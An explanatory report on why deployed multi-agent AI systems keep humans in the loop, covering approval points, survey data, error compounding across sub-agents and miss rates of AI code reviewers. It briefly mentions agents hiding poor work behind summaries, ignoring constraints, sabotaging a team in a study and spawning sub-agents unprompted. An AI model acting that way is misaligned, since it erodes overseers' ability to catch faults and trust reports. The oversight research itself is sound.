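# Why deployed multi-agent AI systems keep a human in the loop

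## What does a human in the loop do in a multi-agent system, and how common is it?

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents that divide a task or work on shared material. Each agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal. It takes an action, such as running code or sending a message, uses the result to choose its next step, and continues until it judges that it has reached the goal.

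Companies build multi-agent systems because several agents can complete work that a single agent can't. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product in which one agent plans a search and starts others to carry out parts of it in parallel. On the company's internal test of research questions, this system beat a single agent by 90.2%. Multi-agent systems also used about fifteen times as many tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) as an ordinary chat. These figures are for the models of mid-2025, and teams of agents have since grown much larger. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin (2026) reports that 1,000 agents together reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

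Most companies that deploy agents keep a person in the process to approve what the agents do or check what they produce. This slows the work down, often by a lot. Whether the delay is justified depends partly on what the person does, which varies more than the phrase "human in the loop" suggests.

### One request, five agents

Suppose someone at an online shop asks for a software change that lets customers download their old invoices. The request goes to a lead agent, which splits a task, hands out the parts and combines the results. It gives the work to three sub-agents. One writes the code that fetches invoices from the database, another builds the page with the download button, and the third writes tests.

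The lead agent then combines the pieces into a pull request, a proposed change to shared code that someone reviews before merging it. A fifth agent reads the pull request and comments on it. This is agent review, in which one agent judges another's work. It is self-review if the same model also wrote the code. A person then merges the pull request, and the button becomes available to customers.

The hierarchy in this example is typical because it makes coordination easier. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they must treat one another as long-lived peers with no clear order of rank. A lead agent that sends out a prompt and gets back a file is treating the other agent as a tool.

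### Where the person can stand

There are five points in the invoice job at which a person could come in.

- Before any work starts, the lead agent can show its plan, and the person can approve or change it.
- During the work, a sub-agent can stop and ask before a single action, such as running a command or deleting a file.
- The person can watch the run without approving anything, and stop it if it goes wrong.
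- Once the pull request is ready, the person can review the output and refuse to merge it.
- After the change has gone live, the person can audit it, by reading the records of what the agents did and looking for damage.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in July and August 2025 and found that they concentrated their effort on the start and end of a job. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own employer, so the findings reflect heavy users at a well-funded company.

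Developers drafted plans with the agent at the start and cut the task into small pieces. One developer learned not to go "completely hands-off" after the agent, left alone, made an important technical decision in one part of a project, lost track of it hours later, and made a different one elsewhere. Developers also set limits in advance, such as a list of things the agent may never delete. These limits are a form of control but not of approval, since the person writes the rule once and the software applies it.

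Developers talked most about reviewing the output after the agent had finished but before the code was in use, which Dhanorkar and colleagues call "post hoc" review. They found this tiresome because code they had not written was harder to understand, and whenever they sent the agent back to fix one fault, they felt they had to read everything again in case it had changed something else. How closely they reviewed the code depended on the stakes. One developer read and approved every line of code that had to fit into a larger system, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype.

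Hardly any of the developers watched the agents while they worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the developers assigned small tasks that the agents finished quickly. If so, leaving agents unwatched may not suit tasks that take hours.

### Approving actions is not the same as reviewing output

Approving commands and reviewing the finished pull request catch different faults. For example, the sub-agent working on the database might test its code by running a command that wipes a table of live customer records. The pull request could still look perfect, and only a person who had to approve the command could have prevented the damage.

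Suppose instead that the code fetches whichever invoice number a customer types in, including other customers' invoices. The sub-agent opened a file, edited it and ran some tests, and each of those actions was harmless. A person could have approved every step with full attention and still missed the fault. Somebody has to read the resulting code to find it.

In commercial tools, people mostly approve individual actions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found approval during the run in 15 production systems. This and limits on what an agent can access were the two most widely deployed kinds of control in industry. Most of the 15 request approval for single commands or calls. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, prompts the user before each shell command, and ChatGPT Actions does so before each call to an outside service. With three sub-agents running,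 the person at the online shop would get a stream of small requests from three different jobs. They would have a decent chance of saving the customer records but would be unlikely to notice the leaking invoices.

An organisation can also vary human oversight by risk. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends letting an automated policy handle low-risk, reversible actions and sending irreversible, novel or high-impact ones to a person. Under this approach, the shop's agents could edit files without asking anyone but would have to ask a person before touching live records.

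### In the loop and on the loop

A person is in the loop if the system cannot continue, or nobody can use its output, until that person has approved or reviewed it. A person is on the loop if they watch the running system and can stop it but need not approve each step, so work continues when they are away.

One system can have a human both in the loop and on the loop. The person at the online shop might be on the loop while the sub-agents write code and in the loop at the merge, because the change does not go live until that person approves it. The later audit is neither, since customers are already using the feature by then.

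A person who watches agents also needs the power to intervene. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists the powers that reviewers need: to stop an agent, pause a workflow, revoke access to tools and roll back staged actions. A person who approves actions has to review them, and someone who approves every long change within two seconds is not doing so. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that when approval is a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than under the written policy. It therefore asks firms that claim human approval for evidence, such as how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject proposals.

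Most of the available figures on human involvement show that a person was part of the process, but very few show what that person did.

### What deployed systems looked like in 2025

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, studied how organisations build and run agents that serve real users. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams, 14 with a system in production and six with a pilot. They also surveyed people who build agents online and received 306 valid responses. Their main analysis covers the 86 survey respondents whose systems were in production or pilot use. Every question was optional, so each figure is based on fewer than 86 answers, sometimes far fewer.

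Among 60 of those systems, 68% run at most 10 steps before a person intervenes, and 47% run fewer than five. The interviews indicate that teams chose these limits. Sixteen of the 20 teams had set the sequence of tasks beforehand and left the agent freedom only within each task. For example, an agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval looks up the patient's coverage, reviews medical necessity and identifies risks, in that order, and cannot choose a different objective. Only one team let its agent explore without such constraints, and only in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes stay contained.

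A limit of 10 steps means the system does little before a person intervenes, but that person may not check the work closely, because "intervention" can mean either a careful review or a quick click.

The study also found that 74% of deployed agents rely mainly on human evaluation, meaning that domain experts, operators or users judge whether the outputs are correct. This figure measures how teams check the quality of their agents' work, not how many systems have a human in the loop. The checking may happen during development, against a set of test questions, long before the agent has any customers. A team that evaluated its agent entirely by human judgement and then let it run without any approval would still count towards the 74%.

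"Mainly" is also a little strong. Only 31 respondents answered, and they could choose several methods. About 23 of the 31 teams use human evaluation, many of them alongside another method, and 52% of respondents chose a language model as judge.

In some of the interviewed teams, the same human review serves as both evaluation and approval. One company has an agent that suggests fixes for its live systems, and an engineer decides whether to carry them out. Two others have a model score its confidence in each response, and experts review the low-confidence responses and a random sample of the high-confidence ones. Every team in the case studies that used a model as a judge paired it with human review. These cases are probably better evidence for the human in the loop than the 74% figure, although they come from only a handful of companies.

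Pan and colleagues recruited participants through events and an online course at Berkeley and through professional networks. They offer their results as qualitative evidence of how practitioners work, not as fixed estimates of prevalence. Both headline figures cover agents of every kind, including those that work alone. The data are also old for this field. The interviewed teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and o3. Later models are far more capable, so a limit of 10 steps that made sense for the older ones may seem too cautious now.

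### What developers reported in 2026

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) report more recent figures in *Let the Agent Do It?*. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others. Their respondents use coding agents in their daily work, whereas Pan and colleagues mostly asked people who build agents for others, so comparing the two studies can't show a trend. Respondents could choose several answers.

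| What respondents said they do | Share |
|---|---|
| Review the agent's changes by hand | 73.9% |
| Interrupt, redirect or stop the agent during the run | 69.2% |
| Read its reasoning trace or logs | 67.0% |
| Check the result once the agent has finished | 52.3% |
| Set limits before the agent starts | 50.5% |
| Let the agent run with little active monitoring | 40.2% |
| Use another tool or agent to check the work | 39.1% |
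| Review changes step by step | 30.8% |
| Approve permission requests by default | 20.6% |

The rows on reviewing by hand, reading logs and using another tool are based on all 115 respondents. The other rows are based on the 107 who had noticed agents asking for permission or were not sure whether they had. While 73.9% said they review changes by hand, only 52.3% said they check the result at the end, which suggests how much the answers depend on the wording of the question.

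Human review of output was thus still the most common practice in the summer of 2026, and almost twice as many respondents reported it as reported a check by another tool or agent. Careful approval of actions was less common. Fewer than half (47.7%) said that they read permission requests carefully, and the fifth who approve by default are hardly in the loop. These figures are also self-reported, and people are more likely to overstate their diligence than to understate it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on usage data instead of self-reports, estimates that 73% of tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) appear to have a human in the loop in some way.

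In the earlier interviews, Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers rarely monitored agents in real time. That seems to conflict with the 69.2% of these respondents who interrupt or redirect agents during a run. Neither study can settle why, but part of the explanation may be that people can interrupt an agent occasionally without watching it steadily. Agents also took on longer jobs in the year between the two studies, which gives people more time to notice a problem.

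Multi-agent systems make all of these practices harder. One interviewee told Salerno and colleagues that it is impossible to see what the sub-agents are doing and which instructions they are following. The person at the online shop has the same difficulty, because the lead agent wrote the instructions for the three sub-agents and combined their results. If the agents misunderstood each other, the pull request may show only the resulting fault.

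### How often agents review agents

Another agent can do the reviewing instead of a human, and agents already do some of it on GitHub, the largest site for shared code. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2,830,284 pull requests that AI agents had written in public activity from January 2024 to mid-April 2026, and detected at least one AI review on 248,641 of them, or 8.8%.

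In most of these cases, the product that wrote the pull request also reviewed it. This happened for 208,145 pull requests, while 45,269 had a review from a different product (4,773 are in both counts). GitHub's own agent, Copilot, reviewed 166,442 of its own pull requests, four fifths of the same-product total, and such reviews may be part of how the product works. Almost all AI reviews of pull requests by agents such as Cursor and Claude Code came from other products. A same-product review does not always mean that a model reviewed its own work, because one product can run several models and two products can share one.

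The practice grew rapidly during 2025. In the first quarter, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found 40 pull requests with a same-product review and 57 with a review by another product. By the third quarter, the counts had risen to 57,080 and 25,492.

All of these counts are lower bounds, because the researchers identified agents by a signature, either characteristic text in the pull request (Claude Code, for instance, adds a line naming Claude as co-author) or an account that the vendor controls. Agents that leave no signature are missing from the data, and some ways of merging code remove the signature. The researchers also excluded about 1.7 million other candidates, nearly all because the only clue was the name of the branch (the separate copy of the code on which the author works), and any user can choose that name.

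The true percentage could be higher or lower than 8.8%, because missing signatures reduce both the number of agent-written pull requests and the number of AI reviews that are counted. The figure covers only public pull requests that the researchers could attribute, and what happens in companies' private code is unknown.

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb collected only reviews that they could attribute to an AI, so a person may also have read any of the 248,641 pull requests, before or after the agent did. Their data also can't be used to tell whether a person carefully read the 2.58 million pull requests with no detected AI review or merged them unread. The little evidence on how carefully people review is not encouraging. Salerno and colleagues cite work by Gao and colleagues, who found that people merged pull requests with an AI co-author faster than purely human ones, and with fewer recorded comments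 and reviews.

### Why keep the person?

The reason practitioners stress most for keeping a human in the loop is reliability. The teams Pan and colleagues interviewed cannot yet count on their agents to behave correctly every time, and most have no quick automatic way to tell when an agent has gone wrong. Another reason is accountability, since someone must explain an outcome and bear its consequences. In *A-SAW* (2026), a workflow in which agents draft software architecture documents, the practitioner's signature transfers responsibility. A third reason is doubt about whether agents can review each other's work. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb warn that an author agent and a reviewer agent that rely on related models may fail in the same places.

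## Why can one weak sub-agent spoil the whole result?

A multi-agent system can be much less reliable than the agents in it. The size of the gap depends on how the parts of the job fit together and on each sub-agent's quality floor, which is the lowest quality of output the rest of the system can count on from it. This floor can be well below the sub-agent's average. For example, a sub-agent that succeeds 95% of the time overall might succeed 99% of the time on simple edits but only 50% of the time on database code, and a lead agent that assigns it database code has to plan for the 50% rate.

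### Two kinds of job

Every part of the online shop's invoice job has to work. If the code that fetches a customer's invoices also fetches other customers' invoices, a flawless download button doesn't fix the error and makes those other invoices easier to download.

Suppose a job has n parts like this, each with the same chance p of being right, and that errors are independent, meaning a mistake in one part doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another. The chance that the whole job is right is then pⁿ. With 20 parts, that chance is 82% if p = 0.99 and 36% if p = 0.95.

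If the parts differ in reliability, the job's chance of success is the product of their individual chances, so it can't be higher than the weakest part's. With 19 parts at 99% and one at 50%, the job succeeds 41% of the time. Making the 19 good parts perfect would raise this only to 50%, while bringing the weak one up to 99% would raise it to 82%.

Other jobs need only one success. Suppose 20 agents each look for the cause of a crash, and each has a 20% chance of finding it. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. A weak agent in this group wastes some money but does little other harm. However, the extra attempts are worth very little unless somebody can recognise the right answer among up to 19 wrong ones.

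A system can also use the second structure to make the first more reliable. If two agents independently attempt each of the 20 parts, and a reliable test picks out a correct version whenever there is one, each part is right 99.75% of the time and the whole job is right 95% of the time. A weak sub-agent is therefore much less of a problem where good automatic tests exist.

In *Is a team only as strong as its weakest link?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the first structure on a simulated software team of five agents: a product manager, an architect, a project manager, an engineer and a tester. The team had to write the game Snake, which the researchers scored on six functions. With Qwen Plus in every role, the team completed all six. The researchers then gave one role at a time to a weaker model, Qwen1.5 32b. The project failed when the engineer was the weak agent, while a weak agent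 in any other role only lowered the completion rate.

When several roles were weak, the completion rate was close to the product of the rates for each weak role alone, as the product rule predicts. The study is small, with one simple game, about ten runs per team and old models. The rule also has less support than it seems to, because the product is zero whenever the engineer is weak, regardless of the other roles. For completion, only the teams with two or three weak members really test it.

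The weak tester lowered the completion rate but made the team look more efficient, because it sent less work back to the engineer. A manager who tracked only cost and output would have mistaken this for an improvement.

### How much a reviewer helps

A reviewer, whether a person or another agent, can raise the floor. Suppose the reviewer finds and fixes a share c of the faulty parts. The chance that a part is right rises from p to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − c). For 20 parts that all have to be right, starting from p = 0.95, this gives:

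| Share of faults fixed (c) | Chance that one part is right | Chance that the whole job is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 36% |
| 1/3 | 96.7% | 51% |
| 0.55 | 97.8% | 63% |
| 0.95 | 99.75% | 95% |

A reviewer that fixes more than half of all faults still leaves the job wrong more than a third of the time. For the whole job to succeed 95% of the time, the reviewer has to fix about 19 faults in 20, so its miss rate (the share of faulty work it accepts) can be no more than about 5%. The next section covers how close agent reviewers come to that.

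Even this is optimistic, since the formula assumes every repair works. If one repair in five fails, a reviewer that finds 95% of the faults fixes only 76% of them, and the job succeeds 79% of the time.

The formula also leaves out false alarms, in which the reviewer rejects sound work. A false alarm may do no harm beyond wasting time. But suppose the reviewer who fixes 55% of faults also rejects 2% of the sound parts, and the sub-agents break those parts while trying to fix them. The job then succeeds 43% of the time instead of 63%. If the reviewer rejects about 3% of the sound parts, the job succeeds no more often than it would without a reviewer. This happens because sound parts outnumber faulty ones by 19 to 1, so even a low false alarm rate affects many of them.

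Independence is probably the least realistic assumption, but dropping it doesn't always lower the chance of success. Sub-agents that run on the same model may all misread the same instruction. If the 20 parts are either all right or all wrong, a job that needs every part succeeds 95% of the time, far above the pⁿ estimate. Shared failures hurt jobs that need only one success, because 20 attempts that fail together are no better than one. A reviewer that shares the sub-agents' blind spots also catches fewer of their errors.

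### What the lead agent gets to read

The lead agent often has too little information to review the parts it combines. Gu and Lin (2026), in *Delegent*, describe a system in which the lead receives each sub-agent's final report but not the output of the sub-agent's tools. The system in *The Harness Effect* (2026) likewise returns a summary of limited length.

The lead agent doesn't read all the evidence its sub-agents gather because doing so would lose much of the benefit of delegating. An agent re-reads everything in its context at every step, so each page that a sub-agent passes up costs money each time.

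But a short report can hide a bad search. In *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested models as support agents for a simulated seller of computer parts. One customer asked about graphics cards from "Vortex Labs", which the database spelled "VortexLabs". Three models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, searched for the name with the space, got no results and reported that the shop didn't carry the cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried other searches instead.

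Those models worked alone and date from 2025, and current ones may well avoid such a simple mistake. If one of them were a sub-agent, though, the lead agent would receive a statement that the shop doesn't stock these cards, which would read the same whether the search was good or bad. A summary also might not reveal that a sub-agent had ignored an ethical constraint.

Anthropic had a similar problem with its 2025 research system. Early versions of its agents tended to choose websites written to rank well in search engines over more authoritative sources such as academic PDFs. Human testers noticed this, and the company added guidance on source quality to the prompts.

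Delegent includes a partial remedy. When a sub-agent reports on a search, it has to quote its evidence, and the software looks up each quotation in the cited document. This catches invented quotations, but it doesn't alert the lead to a better document that the sub-agent never opened.

Agents that talk to each other directly can also lose the important fact. In tests published in August 2026, Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options. The facts known to all four agents favoured the wrong option, while the decisive facts were split among individual agents. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

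Researchers often classify such failures with MAST, a taxonomy that a group at UC Berkeley published in 2025. It has three main categories: flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents (such as when one ignores what another reports) and inadequate checking of the result. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an example of the third, in which agents worked in sequence to estimate a probability. The later agents gave a confident figure without checking that the earlier ones had supplied any substantial evidence.

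According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), two of these failures get worse when each agent holds private information: the lead doesn't ask for clarification, and a task's scope gets distorted as one agent hands it to another.

### How errors grow in different team structures

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google and MIT, is the largest controlled comparison of team structures so far. It covers 260 combinations of model, team structure and benchmark, with the same computing budget for teams and single agents. In "independent" teams, three agents worked separately and the software joined their answers without comparing them. In "centralized" teams, a lead agent directed three sub-agents and checked their work.

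Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralized teams only 4.4 times. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the text that the agents produced. They don't measure how many more tasks failed, an increase the paper puts at only 1.1 to 1.3 times. Single agents already failed 53% of the tasks, so a 17-fold increase in failed tasks was impossible.

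*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) nevertheless quotes the two figures next to a theorem about the chance of failure. Under the theorem, n agents with independent errors can fail at most n times as often as one agent, so three agents can fail at most three times as often.

The success rates are a better guide. Averaged over all six benchmarks, single agents completed 46.6% of tasks, independent teams 37.0% and centralized teams 46.3%. So having a lead check the work brought the team's success rate back up to about that of a single agent.

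The results behind the average varied widely by task. On financial analysis, centralized teams raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. One sub-agent could read the news while another read company filings and a third studied operations. On a benchmark where agents craft objects in Minecraft, the rate fell from 56.8% to 28.2% for teams with a lead agent and to 17.0% for teams without one.

Crafting in Minecraft is a short sequence in which each step depends on the one before. A single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted the object. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting, although only the third job was necessary. Part of the team's loss came from coordination, which used up a fixed budget, so the result isn't pure evidence that errors multiply.

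A model can start a large team of sub-agents without being asked. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 started sub-agents in 89% of its runs, with an average of 4.9 per task, and that heavy delegation was not associated with better results. The study attributed the delegation to the model's preference.

### Cheap sub-agents under a strong lead

Companies have an incentive to use an expensive model as the lead and cheaper ones as sub-agents. Kim and colleagues tested this arrangement on a web research benchmark and found that it did worse than the reverse. GPT-5 leading the much smaller GPT-5 nano scored 19%, while nano leading GPT-5 scored 21%. The scores were 18% and 23% for two Gemini models, and 37% and 42% for two Claude models.

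These gaps are small for a test of 100 questions, though they are all in the same direction. More importantly, with the GPT-5 and Gemini models, both kinds of mixed team scored 13 to 19 points below a team that used the strong model throughout. At least in this test, a strong lead could not make up for weak sub-agents, though the result for Claude is unclear because the paper gives two different scores for the all-strong team, 32% and 43%.

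Gu and Lin got a much better result with a far weaker sub-agent. Their lead agent was GPT-6.1-Sol, and one of their sub-agents was MiniCPM5-2B, which is small enough to run on a laptop. On its own, MiniCPM solved none of the 30 long coding tasks it was tested on. The table shows the results on 50 such tasks.

| Lead and sub-agents | Without delegation rules | With delegation rules |
|---|---|---|
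| Sol with Sol | 29 solved | 34 solved |
| Sol with Qwen3.8-27B | 28 solved | 29 solved |
| Sol with MiniCPM5-2B | 22 solved | 30 solved |

The rules were a short instruction for the lead to hand over work that needs many tool calls, such as searching the code and running tests, and to make a few targeted checks itself. In practice, the lead kept the main coding tasks. With the rules, the team with MiniCPM did as well as Sol had without them, and the cost of using Sol fell to a third.

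A difference of seven or eight tasks out of 50 could be partly luck. Still, the rules made the most difference to the weakest sub-agent, as one would expect if the danger is giving it work it can't do. A weak model that looks for a file will sometimes miss it, but the lead can open the file and check. If the same model writes subtle database code, checking it may take as much skill as writing it. Sol solved 34 tasks with Sol as its sub-agent, which suggests that weaker sub-agents still reduced the number of tasks solved.

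*Partial Routing* (2026) offers a more systematic way to decide what to hand over. It runs the strong and the weak model on the same tasks in advance and scores both on each recurring subtask. It then weighs the saving against a measure of risk based on both the average drop in quality and the worst drop in any trial. Including the worst drop is sensible because a sub-agent that is usually excellent may still occasionally do terrible work. But users may encounter worse results than any seen in the trials.

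The lead agent also has to be good enough to delegate reliably, because the option to delegate mostly gives a weak lead another way to fail. *The Harness Effect* rated delegation reliability at about 0.85 for the two strongest of six models and at 0.42 to 0.45 for the fast ones.

### When a weak member does little harm

Some teams don't multiply their members' errors, but they don't pick out the best answer either. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) studied self-organising teams of agents of equal rank. The teams scored 6.3% to 41.1% below their best member on machine learning benchmarks, yet a member told to sabotage the work did very little damage. Both results occurred because the teams gave little extra weight to any one member, whether expert or saboteur. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) also found only modest harm from mixing models.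 Its six mixed teams scored an average of 3.3 percentage points lower on coordination than teams of identical models, but most of them did better on basic tasks.

Weaker sub-agents can do very well on work that splits into independent parts. Anthropic's 2025 research system, which used Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 as sub-agents, clearly beat a single Opus 4 agent. One test question asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The single agent searched for them one after another and failed, while the team divided up the search and succeeded. If a sub-agent gets one company wrong, the error doesn't affect the entries for the others.

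This doesn't show that very weak sub-agents would be good enough, because Sonnet 4 was a strong model for its time. The team could also use more tokens, and Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance on a related benchmark. Anthropic also warned that such systems were a poor fit for jobs with many dependencies between agents, and noted that most coding offers less work that agents can do in parallel.

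In August 2026, Anthropic published experiments with both kinds of work. In the first, 45 agents running Claude Mythos Preview searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. They shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. The group found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for agents that worked independently.

The comparison favors the coordinated group, which used 27 million tokens to the independent agents' 6.5 million and could search anywhere, while the others had to stay in the core directories of each project. About half of the 266 flaws lay outside those directories. Inside them, the two methods found similar numbers of flaws per token. The experiment does show that a weak member does little harm in this kind of work, because an agent that misses a flaw doesn't invalidate the flaws that others find, and the final check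 keeps its false reports out of the total.

The second experiment asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build an online fantasy game in 12 hours. The parts of the game depended on each other, and the games were poor whatever the size of the group. The games didn't run at a speed suited to humans, and their interfaces were incomprehensible. Assigning roles in advance or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

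The dependencies were probably part of the problem for the older models. Groups of 80 agents running Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 each opened around 900 pull requests and merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. But newer models merged most of their pull requests and still produced bad games. The smallest group had 10 agents, so the test can't show whether one agent would have done better. Anthropic attributes the bad games to the models' poor taste in games and says they need a lot of human direction. If so, a person who only checked the finished parts for errors would have stepped in too late.

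## How many faults does an agent find in another agent's work?

Agent reviewers find many faults, but they miss far too many to guarantee a good result. The job with 20 essential parts in the earlier example needed a reviewer that missed no more than about 5% of faults. In a November 2026 test of code review, the best model accepted 45% of the faulty changes. Other tests produced better and worse results, partly because they used different kinds of faults and defined success differently.

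### Is checking easier than doing?

Reviewing looks easier than writing because one failing input is enough to prove that code is wrong. The online shop's invoice code has to work for every customer, but a reviewer can show that it leaks by logging in as one customer, entering another customer's invoice number and getting that invoice back.

*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) similarly argues that, in reasoning, a model solving a problem has to discover a whole chain of consistent steps, while a reviewer only has to check whether a given chain is valid. *Hard2Verify* (2025) provides limited evidence for this from difficult mathematics. When three models judged the steps of their own solutions, the share of steps they judged correctly was nearly always higher than the share they had got right. A model that approved every step would judge exactly that second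 share correctly, so the result shows only that the models nearly always did better than approving everything.

To find faults, a reviewer has to know what the code was meant to do. Suppose the request for an invoice feature never mentions that customers should see only their own invoices. Unless the reviewer supplies that rule itself, code that shows customers each other's invoices will look finished.

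A reviewing agent also has to think of the right input. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a change to Django, a Python framework for building websites. The new code had to reject any value other than true or false in a certain kind of search, so the agent writing it checked whether the value was one of those two. But Python treats the number 1 as equal to "true", so the code still accepted 1, an input few reviewers would think to try.

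Omissions are particularly hard to see, because a list of changes doesn't show what the author left out. Guo and colleagues examined 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to resolve software issues. Of these, 101 were defective, and 76 of those left out something necessary. In one set of nine omissions, a small reviewer model that read only the changes approved all nine.

It's unsafe to assume that a model can check whatever it can produce. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites research that found the advantage of checking to be fragile when the checker is imperfect, and other research in which models were better at producing answers than at checking them.

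### Misses and false alarms

The table shows how to work out a reviewer's miss rate and false alarm rate, using figures for Claude Opus 5.5 from a test by Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*

| Code changes | Accepted | Rejected | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 faulty | 25 | 30 | Miss rate: 25/55 = 45% |
| 35 sound | 33 | 2 | False alarm rate: 2/35 = 6% |

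The rates at which a reviewer rejects defective and acceptable work mean little separately, since a reviewer that rejects everything never misses a fault. In one test, Guo and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 an organised summary of what each change covered and what might be missing, without checking whether the summary was right. The model rejected 91% of the defective changes, but also 86% of the acceptable ones.

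### The Claude 5.5 test

Shen and colleagues used 90 patches (proposed code changes) that AI agents had written to resolve real issues in Django. Every patch had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, so the issues counted as solved.

To find out which patches were wrong, the researchers used stricter tests from *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026). Yu and colleagues had a language model write tests for code that a patch affects but the original tests never run. The model then wrote plausible but faulty patches that still passed, and added tests to reject them.

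One of the Django issues shows why stricter tests were necessary. Django had to pass a database password to another program as text. The original test used a text password, so 25 patches passed even though they didn't convert other kinds of password to text. Those patches failed a test with a non-text password. Across the benchmark's top 30 agents, the stricter tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, or about one in five.

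Shen and colleagues then rechecked every label and changed 11 of them, which left 55 wrong patches and 35 correct ones. Three Claude models reviewed each patch at three settings for effort, which controls how much work a model does before it answers. Each reviewer had the text of the issue and the whole codebase, and could run code and write its own tests, but had no internet access. Shen and colleagues instructed the reviewers to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered.

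| Model | Effort | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 67% | 6% | $0.044 |
| Opus 5.5 | Medium | 47% | 6% | $0.095 |
| Opus 5.5 | High | 45% | 6% | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 65% | 6% | $0.023 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Medium | 60% | 9% | $0.027 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | High | 49% | 9% | $0.047 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 78% | 6% | $0.002 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Medium | 64% | 20% | $0.004 |
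| Haiku 5.5 | High | 51% | 11% | $0.008 |

More effort helped every model, although Opus made nearly all of its gain by the medium level. At low effort, Opus approved 18 patches without using its reasoning step, and six of those were wrong. Shen and colleagues tested only three of Opus's five effort levels, so Opus might do somewhat better at a higher setting.

The misses don't seem to be due to chance. When Shen and colleagues repeated 20 of the high-effort Opus reviews, every verdict stayed the same. Familiarity with the code didn't help either. Opus could reproduce many of Django's official fixes from memory, but it accepted wrong patches more often on the issues whose fixes it remembered best, though those issues may have been harder to review.

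The 45% miss rate applies only to faults that got past the original tests, which had already removed the patches with more obvious faults. A reviewer that saw those too would probably catch a larger share. However, many companies run their tests before the review, so they most need a reviewer to catch the faults that tests miss.

Two of the three researchers are from Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that has a model review every change, but the results offer little support for using it.

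### Were the wrong patches really wrong?

The biggest doubt about these figures is that the stricter tests may check for behaviour the issue never asked for, because they were derived from the official fixes. Shen and colleagues used Opus 5.5 to assess whether the issue required the tested behaviour for each of the 55 wrong patches. It classified the behaviour as required for only 6, not required for 32, and unclear for 14. The other three had no failing test, because the researchers had found those faults by reading the code.

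A reviewer that accepted one of the 32 may have been right. Excluding those 32 leaves 23 wrong patches. At high effort, Opus accepted 8 of these (35%), Sonnet 9 (39%) and Haiku 11 (48%). On the six clearest cases, Opus and Sonnet accepted one each and Haiku accepted two. Six patches are too few for a reliable rate, and a single model made the judgement after the results were known. Still, the miss rate for faults that clearly matter could be well below 45%, though it would have to be much lower again to reach 5%.

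The false alarms are also open to dispute. Across all nine combinations of model and effort, the reviewers rejected correct patches 27 times, and in 18 of those cases they pointed to a real defect that the official fix shares.

Reviewers often noticed a defect and accepted the patch anyway. Of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, 111 described the defect that the stricter test checks. At high effort, Opus named the defect in its reviews of 36 of the 55 wrong patches (65%), but accepted 14 of those 36. Language models judged whether each review described the defect, and no person checked their classification. If it's roughly right, someone who reads the reviewer's comments will learn of more faults than someone who looks only at the verdict. They may also have to read more unfounded worries, but it's unclear how many, because the researchers didn't classify the comments on correct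 patches that the reviewers accepted.

### What gets past the reviewer

The share of accepted work that is still wrong depends on how much of the incoming work was wrong to begin with. If w is the share of incoming patches that are wrong, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate, then the share of accepted patches that are wrong is

wm / (wm + (1 − w)(1 − f)).

The stricter tests reject about one in six of the Django patches that pass the original tests. At that rate, 100 of 600 patches would be wrong. Opus at high effort would accept about 45 of the wrong patches and 471 of the 500 sound ones, so 8.8% of the patches it accepted would still be wrong. The figure is 9.7% for Sonnet and 10.3% for Haiku.

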